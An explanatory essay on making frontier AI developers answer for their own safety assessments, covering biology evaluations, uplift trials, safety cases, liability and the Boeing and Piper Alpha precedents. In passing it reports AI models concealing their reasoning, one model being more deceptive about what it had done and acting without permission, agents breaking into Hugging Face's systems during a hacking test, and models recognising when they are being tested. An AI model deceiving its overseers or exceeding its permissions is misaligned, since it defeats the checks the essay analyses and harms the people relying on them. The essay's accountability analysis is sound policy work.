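# Making AI developers answer for their own safety assessments

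## What is a safety assessment, and what does it mean to answer for one?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, summarise research and converse on almost any subject. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Most US laws on these companies apply to those that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Knowledge that makes such a model useful to a biologist or a security engineer could also help somebody build a weapon or break into a power station's network. Developers therefore test each new model before release and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That overall judgement is a safety assessment, and the company that stands to earn money from the release usually makes it.

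### What goes into an assessment

A safety assessment draws on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things. Evaluators often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, because a refusal hides what the model knows. The way refusals are scored can decide the outcome. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives figures for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations in October 2026. The model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on a test of biological-risk knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training might conceal, the score rose to 85.0%, above the company's indicative threshold of 80% for "high" capability.

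Tests of safeguards measure whether the protections around a model work, including its training to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations and block some of them) and checks on who the user is. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, runs one such test from outside the AI companies. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts that specialists wrote and sorted by risk, from topics that nobody should get help with to ordinary biology. The test measures the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of benign prompts that it answers. Both measures are necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first but be useless to biologists.

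A safety assessment combines the two kinds of test and covers the model together with its safeguards and its users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. The two forms therefore pose different risks despite having the same capability.

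A safety framework is a developer's written rules on which risks it tests for, which thresholds matter and what it does when a model crosses one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine contained capability thresholds, and nine contained conditions for halting a release. Each developer writes its own framework, so each sets the standard its own models must meet.

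A model report, which companies often call a system card, states the results for one model. Companies also revise these reports. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows this structure in its chapter on models that might act against their developer's intentions. Numbered claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", support an overall judgement, so a critic can dispute a particular step.

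### One claim, from test to publication

To test the claim "this model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon", somebody first has to decide what "novice" and "materially" mean, and what the help is measured against. Developers have chosen differently. The definitions below come from METR's comparison, except Anthropic's, which comes from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026.

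| Developer | Who gets the help | What crosses the line | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
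| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Help to develop a weapon, for instance through detailed advice | Not stated |

The last column matters a lot because a new model may add very little to what rival models already offer and still add a great deal to what a novice could find in 2021. A developer that measures only the small increase over its previous model could pass every assessment while the total increase kept growing.

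The most direct way to design a test is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, the other also had Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Uplift is the difference between the groups' average scores. With nine people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.47 of a standard deviation (the square root of 2/9), so the difference has to be close to a full standard deviation before it is unlikely to be due to chance. A trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect, though it can detect a large one.

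Someone with a written plan also has more work to do before they have a weapon. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of a 2025 study in which novices did real laboratory work with the help of language models, which frequently gave incorrect advice. It isn't safe to assume that this result holds for much stronger models developed since.

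Automated tests are cheaper, and outside specialists helped build several of them for Mythos 5.1. SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science worked with Anthropic on two long virology tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar mix at OpenAI, with two exploratory biology tests that OpenAI made itself and a simulated laboratory test from an outside firm, Sequitur Research.

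*Who runs it?* Mostly the developer. Anthropic states that it ran the majority of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, with external evaluators for some.

*Who judges the result?* Anthropic had decided that a score of 0.80 on the virology tasks would be notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. It scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, where human experts averaged 0.221. In a third test, it had to design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, and it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test is very informative about real biological viability and plans to drop it. Biology experts also rated the model's uplift, giving it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts likened the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

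Anthropic worded its conclusion from this mixed evidence in more than one way, so anyone who wanted to hold the company to its finding would first have to choose a version. In the executive summary, it states that the model has the capability to help people with a basic technical background. Later it calls the matter difficult to settle with full confidence and notes that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability. After the automated results, it writes that the model "may cross" the threshold.

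Under any of these wordings, Anthropic no longer relies on the claim in its original form. The change took about a year and a half. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI warned that coming models could help people with little scientific expertise to create dangerous agents. In the same year, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave such help and released it with stronger safeguards. For Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller 2026 model, Anthropic still judged, with uncertainty, that the uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability was "limited". For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic claims only that the model poses a low, though "not negligible", risk *with its safeguards in place*. The argument now depends less on what the model knows than on whether classifiers, access controls and protection against theft work.

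The developer decides whether to release a model. Anthropic writes that external evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions, which is less than requiring their consent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and Frontier Design all tested the successor model before its release in November 2026.

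*Who tells the public?* The developer does this too, in a system card on release day and, in Anthropic's case, in risk reports on a separate schedule. But safeguards can change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. The company wanted fewer false alarms and continued to block dual-use work such as virology. That decision may well have been right, but when the argument for safety rests on the safeguards, changing them reopens the assessment. SecureBio's tracking also suggests that safeguards change after release. In early November 2026, the share of benign biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%, with no change in the prompts.

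### Three meanings of "responsible"

People who agree that developers should be responsible for their safety assessments may mean different things. They may mean that a developer must do the assessment, that it must explain and defend the assessment to somebody else, which is the ordinary sense of being accountable, or that it must pay compensation or a fine if the assessment was wrong.

These duties require different things in practice. Suppose a developer claims in good faith that its model cannot help people with undergraduate degrees make a pathogen, and two such people then use the model to make one. If the developer's only duty was to assess the model, it met that duty by running competent tests. If it also has to account for the assessment, it must produce the test results, including the unfavorable ones, and explain why it thought they were good enough. Whether it must pay for the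 harm is a separate question, since a developer that made no mistake could still have to pay and a careless one might not.

The incentives also differ. A company that only has to test is rewarded for running more tests. If it has to explain its assessment, it has an incentive to give reasons that hold up when an informed reader checks them. Liability rewards a company for being right, but it can also tempt the company to write less down, because its records may end up in court.

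If a developer pays SecureBio to write a safety test and Deloitte to grade it, most people would still expect the developer to answer for the release.

### Five parts of a responsibility regime

A responsibility regime is a set of binding rules that settles who must assess safety, what standard the assessment must meet, who checks it, and what happens after a failure. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper on the subject, named three building blocks: safety standards, visibility for regulators, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. To settle who answers for an assessment, it helps to divide these further into a named duty-holder, a standard, evidence, someone entitled to demand an account, and a consequence. The biological-weapons claim fails in a different way depending on which of these is missing.

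Without a **named duty-holder**, no contributor answers for the whole assessment. One firm may write the test, contractors take it, another firm grade it, and a team at the developer summarise the grades. If the resulting safety claim turns out to be false, each can truthfully say that its own part was sound.

Without a **standard**, no result can contradict the claim. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described usable thresholds as observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The 0.80 line on the virology tasks comes close to this, but Anthropic's higher threshold, for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop *novel* weapons, does not. The commentator Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November 2026 model fell short of the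 higher threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have crossed it. The UK paper offers a partial defence of this vagueness, conceding that the science is too young for predefined tests to catch every risk, so some judgement has to remain.

An assessment, unlike an assurance, rests on **evidence**. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found a human uplift trial at only one of the seven developers it listed. The others could report benchmark scores, but good scores do not establish whether a model makes people more capable. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes a February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues on this gap: models did increasingly well on biology benchmarks, but it remained unclear whether they made novices more capable than the internet alone did.

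Suppose the duty-holder, the threshold and the test results all exist, but nobody is **entitled to demand an account**. A blogger can ask why a score of 0.81 was tolerable. Companies often answer such questions, but they may also stay silent or hand over only a summary. A regulator, court or board with a right to the underlying records can demand to see them.

The remaining part is a **consequence**. Developers do correct mistakes voluntarily. Infobae reports that in October 2026 OpenAI lowered a published biology score for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the original run had used web search and the comparison models' runs had not. That correction did OpenAI little harm. Developers may be less willing to admit an error when doing so would delay a profitable launch, and rules impose penalties, suspensions or liability with such cases in mind.

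### From guidance to law, 2023 to 2026

In a July 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. They discussed a supervisory authority with power to punish and a licence for releasing frontier models. According to METR, the first developer adopted a safety framework that September.

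The UK government issued its paper on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The paper listed nine processes, including risk assessment, external evaluation, vulnerability reporting and preparations to pause if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. The government said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination" and left companies to decide which applied to them.

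On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, under which each company would assess its models before release, set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release it. Under a heading that calls them "accountable", the organisations also agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and resources internally.

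Of the five parts, the Seoul commitments supplied duty-holders, a standard that each company would write for itself, and some published evidence. They gave nobody the right to demand an account and attached no consequence to failure. Governments meant to do more on the standard, and the UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed at the Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people make biological and chemical weapons. By December 2025, METR counted twenty companies that had made the commitments and twelve that had published a framework.

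Binding rules followed. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and they can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories to the code define measurable tiers of risk. California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Much of what the bill requires was already in the Seoul text, including thresholds for catastrophic risk and a published framework, but the bill legally obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Anthropic now maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the EU and California rules, alongside its original voluntary policy.

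## Why make the developer responsible for assessing its own models?

The EU and California rules both leave the safety assessment to the company that builds the model. So does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that six US technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* quotes its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants each company to take responsibility for its own products and rejects even industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

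People defend this arrangement with four separate arguments, based on knowledge, cost, burden of proof and fairness. Some are reasons for the developer to run the tests, and others are reasons for it to defend the results or to pay when they are wrong. The distinction matters because the main objection, that a company has a stake in finding its own model safe, weakens the case for some of these duties much more than for others.

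### The developer knows the most

The argument from knowledge runs as follows:

1. A good assessment depends on access to the model, to the people who trained it, and to the records of its training and use.
2. The developer has this access earlier and in more depth than anyone else.
3. Whoever can assess a model best should assess it.
4. Therefore the developer should assess its own models.

There is good evidence for the premise about access. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists seven safety tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security vulnerabilities, monitoring use for illicit requests, and hardening the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into ignoring its safety training. Three of the seven tasks are giving safety information to the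 public, usage data to the public and government, and the model itself to government testers, so the developer holds some of its knowledge on other people's behalf.

Developers also use their models internally before selling them, so they see failures that outsiders can't. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after such failures. Its engineers turned them into new evaluations, which an outside tester would not have known to build, and found that a model that did better on those evaluations also behaved more safely in production. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, relaying a report by Axios, describes staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who worry that some unreleased models are becoming too capable to release safely. Axios's sources said that some of these models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning.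 If that is right, only employees could have warned anyone.

But a developer can have the records without knowing what is in them. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own technical report, published that August, OpenAI did not establish that its agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

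The developer also has more access than outsiders partly because it chooses how much to give them. The Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September 2026 that they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Skill is harder to share than access, and ETV Bharat reports that some in the industry doubt the US government's testing centre has the expertise or money to examine the most complex models.

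The weakest premise is that the developer should judge its models because it knows them best. A defendant usually knows better than anyone else in the courtroom what happened. That is a good reason to question him and demand his papers, but nobody thinks it is a reason to let him deliver the verdict. The developer's knowledge is likewise a strong reason for it to test its models and disclose what it finds, but a poor reason to let it make the final judgement.

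### The cheapest way to prevent harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. When several parties could prevent a harm, the law should therefore put the burden on the "cheapest cost avoider", the one that can prevent it at the lowest cost. If a frontier developer can prevent misuse of its model more cheaply than its customers or potential victims, the burden should fall on the developer.

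Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 2% chance of contributing to a biological attack that does $5 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million. The developer could reduce it by adding safeguards, business customers by screening their own users, and companies that make DNA to order by tightening their checks.

| Who acts (all figures invented) | Cost of acting | Expected loss that remains | Total |
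|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100m | $100m |
| Developer | $20m | $25m | $45m |
| Business customers | $60m | $50m | $110m |
| DNA companies | $30m | $60m | $90m |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Customer screening would cost more than it saved, because thousands of firms would each have to repeat the same work. But if the law lets strangers bear the $100 million loss, spending $20 million would save the developer nothing, so it does nothing. A legal duty makes it take the strangers' loss into account.

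Nobody can defend 2%, or any other figure, as the chance of an attack, but the ranking doesn't depend on it. The developer's safeguards cost less than either alternative and remove a larger share of the risk, so the developer comes out ahead at any probability. The probability does matter for whether anyone should act at all. With these costs, the safeguards pay for themselves once the chance of an attack is above about 0.5%.

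Assessment has a value of its own in this example. Suppose that only one model in five is dangerous and that each dangerous model carries a 10% chance of an attack, which gives the same 2% on average. A developer that cannot tell the models apart has to protect all of them, and protection plus the expected loss that remains averages $45 million per model. With a reliable $4 million test, it could protect only the dangerous ones, and the average total would fall to $33 million. That is $4 million for the test plus one fifth of the $145 million total for a protected dangerous model. An outside body that had to learn the model from scratch might need $20 million for an equally good test. The average total would then be $49 million, which is more than the total for protecting every model without testing.

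Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later restated the idea in a 1972 article as a search for the party best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and then to act on the comparison. That task is close to what a safety assessment involves.

American courts have long reasoned about cost in this way. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The owner had followed the custom of the trade, since most tugs had no receiver. The court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same logic, a developer could not defend a thin assessment by showing that its rivals' assessments were equally thin.

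The cheapest avoider can depend on how a developer releases its model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Ball points out that anyone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards with little computing power. If safeguards on such a model removed only a tenth of the risk in the example, the developer's total would rise to $110 million and the DNA companies would become the cheapest avoiders. Even then, only the developer could have decided not to publish the weights.

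### Who has to show what

Testing often ends without a clear answer. Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining doubt counts for or against release, and the argument from burden of proof is about that decision:

1. If outsiders must show that a model is dangerous, doubt counts in favour of release. If the developer must show that it is safe, doubt counts against.
2. Releasing a dangerous model by mistake does more harm, and harm that is harder to undo, than delaying a safe one by mistake.
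3. Rules should guard against the worse mistake.
4. Therefore the developer should have to show that its model is safe.

Drug regulation is the usual precedent. In the United States, a drug maker must show through clinical trials that a drug is safe and effective before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it for sale. The FDA can refuse approval without proving that the drug is harmful.

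In 2023 people who work on AI risk debated online whether AI companies should carry the same burden. One writer opened the debate by objecting to a norm that seemed to be emerging, in which a small outside team looked for dangerous capabilities and everyone presumed the model safe if the team found none. The writer wanted developers to provide evidence of safety and a government or government-approved body to review it. When pressed on what evidence would count, the writer suggested that researchers might one day understand a model's inner workings well enough to explain nearly all of its decisions, but admitted that concrete answers did not yet exist.

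One critic replied that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so the proposal, read literally, would ban AI development, and anyone who wanted a ban should say so. The critic expected looser readings to cause other problems. Companies might have to file thousands of pages that only a large compliance department could produce, or prove something narrow and irrelevant, such as that a model would never print a racial slur. Another participant agreed with the norm but preferred the phrase "burden of evidence", because in practice a developer would report how hard it had tried to attack its own model and that it had found no problems.

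The impossibility objection defeats a demand for mathematical proof, but the industries that bear this burden have never had to provide one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the aim of a safety case as showing that a system is *acceptably* safe in a given context. Similarly, Anthropic thought in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and proposed a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Requiring such an argument is not a ban, because developers can produce one, but it still constrains them because they can also fail to.

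"Burden of evidence" is the better phrase, provided it means more than a report of effort. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail. The testers can then be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of trials. If the true rate were one in a thousand, all 300 attempts would still fail about three times out of four, and 10,000 attempts after release would succeed about ten times. Real attackers also learn from one another, so their attempts are not independent. A developer that reports only that it tried hard and found nothing has left out how likely its search was to find an existing problem.

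Several participants worried about using the FDA as a model, because critics have long accused it of keeping good medicines from patients. One preferred aviation regulation. The reply was that aviation regulators have an easier job, since the public rarely complains that aircraft are built too carefully and airlines can spread the cost over their passengers. An AI regulator would be in the FDA's position, facing loud complaints both when it was too strict and when it was too lenient. Others feared that a heavy burden would hold back careful companies and let careless ones get ahead.

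Another objection was that it may be harder to catch a capable model hiding its intentions from testers than to train one without hidden intentions. If regulators settled on a particular set of behavioural tests, companies might work to pass those tests and neglect training methods that would do more good. The participants answered that a regulator should accept several kinds of evidence, including evidence about how the developer trained the model, which seems right.

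The drug analogy also fails at a more basic level. Clinical trials follow a settled method, in which researchers randomly assign patients to groups and declare in advance what they will measure. Patients later take the same drug that was tested. But AI developers change their models' weights almost weekly, as Ball observes, and they sell the models for nearly any purpose. A drug also cannot recognise that it is being tested, whereas OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether their models do. One difference, however, strengthens the case for placing the burden on the company. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the patient who chose to take it, whereas a pathogen engineered with a model's help would spread among people who had never used the model.

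By late 2026 the leaders of at least one large developer accepted much of this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. Someone would have to judge whether those safeguards are adequate, but Altman and Brockman have not said who. Their text also leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments might have.

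### Answering for a risk that pays

The argument from fairness is the simplest of the four. A company that profits by exposing other people to a risk they did not choose should answer for that risk, and frontier developers profit this way.

Kierans and colleagues find a precedent in nuclear power, where operators that fail to take adequate security measures remain liable for harm that third parties cause. A developer whose model helps a criminal is in a fairly similar position, at least if the developer could have foreseen the misuse.

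But customers also earn money with these models, and the public benefits from cheaper software and faster research. Someone who builds a weapon with a model's help is also far more to blame than the company that developed the model. For reasons like these, Ball proposes that developers who submit to private oversight and meet a higher standard of care should be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Some division of responsibility like this seems fair, as long as the developer keeps a share that reflects its own choices.

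A harder problem is that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe. US law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, and Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits the compensation but not the harm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi says he would accept some expected damage from OpenAI's training runs if the company could comfortably pay for it and did, but he regards unbounded damage as a very different situation. For the worst risks, holding a developer responsible afterwards is not enough, so a fair rule must also require something of it before release.

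Fairness doesn't determine who should run the tests. A government could charge developers for assessments done by someone else, and those who profit from the risk would still pay to have it assessed.

### A company in a race

A problem for all of these arguments is that the developer wants a particular answer. Frontier developers spend enormous sums on a model, and rivals release competing ones within weeks. If a developer finds its model too dangerous to release, it loses revenue at once and may lose customers to a less careful company. If it wrongly finds the model safe enough, the release goes ahead and most of the harm falls on other people, perhaps years later, in a form that nobody can trace back to the model.

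This can distort an assessment even if no one lies. Staff choose what counts as a novice, what to compare the model with, and how long to spend trying to get its best performance on a dangerous task. An evaluation that stops early will tend to understate what the model can do. When expert graders disagree, somebody decides how much weight each of them gets. Each of these choices can be reasonable on its own and still slightly favour release. The people who make them often own shares in the company and sincerely believe that the world is better off if it wins.

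Outsiders have trouble detecting bias in a developer's assessment of its own models. Kierans and colleagues argue that competition rewards companies for putting speed ahead of thorough safety work, and that secrecy makes self-reported claims difficult or impossible to verify. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) singled out false negatives, where a developer judges a model to be below a danger threshold it has actually crossed. She found that company frameworks at the time needed mechanisms to hold developers accountable for such mistakes.

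The invented figures from the cost argument show how quickly bias can erase the developer's advantage. The developer's $4 million test was the best option because it caught every dangerous model. Each dangerous model it misses is released without safeguards, at an expected loss of $500 million instead of a total of $145 million with them. If the test misses more than about 17% of dangerous models, skipping it and protecting every model would be cheaper. Above about 23%, even the outsider's $20 million test costs less overall than the developer's.

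A race can lead to the release of a dangerous model even if every company is honest, because one overly optimistic assessment is enough, however careful the others are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each build a similarly dangerous model and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the models is released.

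Two recent decisions by OpenAI suggest that commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, the most severe level in its framework, and kept a significant number of workloads paused until they could meet stricter security rules. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi, it did so because OpenAI's own tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission.

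The cancelled release is weaker evidence of OpenAI's restraint than it looks. An agent that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel it as well as a safety one, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A better test of a company's restraint would be a model that customers loved but that endangered other people. The paused training is more impressive because OpenAI gave something up, though the pause followed a publicly known break-in. Both examples also suffer from selection bias, because the public hears when a company stops a model but may never hear about one it should have stopped.

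OpenAI's own explanation supports the objection's main premise that developers face commercial pressure, even if the company resisted that pressure when it decided to pause. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that the most cautious companies do not fall behind.

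A defender of Zuckerberg's position could reply that a company known for dangerous products loses customers, staff and investors, and that several companies with different methods may catch more problems than one shared standard. This is reasonable for harms that customers notice, but it doesn't help much with a rare catastrophe, because a company can risk one for years while looking exactly like a careful company.

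The reasons for having developers test their models and explain the results still hold despite the conflict of interest. But the conflict is a reason against letting them make the final judgement unchecked, so most proposals add an auditor of some kind. Companies in aviation and offshore oil have long assessed their own safety, with very different results.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that an aircraft design is safe before the aircraft can carry passengers. It has long lacked the staff to check everything itself, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a unit of Boeing employees, paid by Boeing, carries out certification tasks on the FAA's behalf. The justification is that Boeing's engineers understand Boeing's aircraft best.

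The FAA certified the first 737 MAX, the twelfth variant of a 1960s design, on 8 March 2017 (House Transportation Committee, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, 2020). Boeing had added software called MCAS to compensate for the effect of larger engines. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, based on the reading of a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

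The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), based on an investigation by the committee's majority staff, blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". One of the assumptions was that pilots would react to an MCAS malfunction within about four seconds. In a Boeing simulator, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic, but the FAA did not learn of it. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* adds that Boeing concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots, and that everyone who worked on the programme could see the pressure to keep to the schedule. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

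The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, even though both had followed the established process, as AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. Engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing struggled to balance oversight with their own certification work. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

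Boeing's case is especially damaging to the argument from knowledge because people inside the company did have the knowledge that the argument assumes. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that managers had not listened to line engineers with the relevant expertise during the certification of the 737 MAX and the 787. Their knowledge protected nobody because they could not stop the aircraft themselves and it did not reach the regulator, who could.

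The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades before the 737 MAX crashes, and flying became remarkably safe in that time, so the crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. But Boeing's engineers applied detailed public standards on behalf of a regulator that could refuse a certificate, and most frontier AI developers have no such standards or regulator. AI failures could also be harder to trace and contain. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and investigators used the flight recorders to confirm the common cause within weeks. If someone used a model to help make a pathogen, the pathogen would carry no record of the model's role, and a developer that had published the model's weights could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

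### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, gas escaped and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British sector of the North Sea. Workers had restarted a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The fire killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. He wanted operators to demonstrate that they had found and controlled the major hazards on each installation, rather than rely on compliance with detailed rules. Since 1992, regulations have required an operator to submit a safety case for each installation and have the regulator accept it before running the installation. Responsibility for safety moved from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive, so the department that promoted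 oil production no longer oversaw its safety.

Risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator has to keep adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This standard is stricter than the calculation in the invented example, because the operator must still add a protection that costs somewhat more than it saves. The operator does the analysis and writes the case, in line with the arguments from knowledge and cost, but it must also persuade somebody who is free to refuse.

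There has not been another disaster on that scale in British waters, which is encouraging but statistically weak evidence. By 1988, there had been one such disaster in about twenty years of British offshore production. At that rate, there would still be a roughly 18% chance of seeing none in the 34 years since the new regulations. Reported leaks of oil and gas, which are much more common and so more informative, fell substantially from their level in the 1990s. But operators also installed better shut-off valves and refuges over the same period, perhaps partly because of the safety cases, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the cases and how much from the equipment.

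An accepted safety case does not guarantee a safe platform. Between 2004 and 2007 the regulator inspected about a hundred installations and found poor maintenance of safety-critical equipment on many of them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Kierans and colleagues cite research describing a similar problem in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite its formal procedures.

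Offshore operators can assess their platforms more easily than AI developers can assess their models. Engineers know how gas burns and what pressure a wall can withstand, and they have decades of records on how often valves fail, so a regulator can redo an operator's calculations. A platform also stays much the same for years, and its blast walls perform the same whether or not an inspector is watching.

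AI testing has no settled methods of this kind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described the methodology as still at an early stage and said best practices would require more research. For models too weak to cause a catastrophe, it suggested a safety case that simply showed this weakness. More capable models would need an argument that safeguards worked, or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause harm, and both are much harder to support. Kasirzadeh found in the same year that companies had not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds, and that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses, had fundamental limits as a measuring tool. A regulator could judge whether the reasoning in an AI safety case was coherent, but would have far less independent knowledge to check the numbers.

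### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI extended the offshore idea to AI training in September 2026, days after it had paused work on its most capable models. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI training can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

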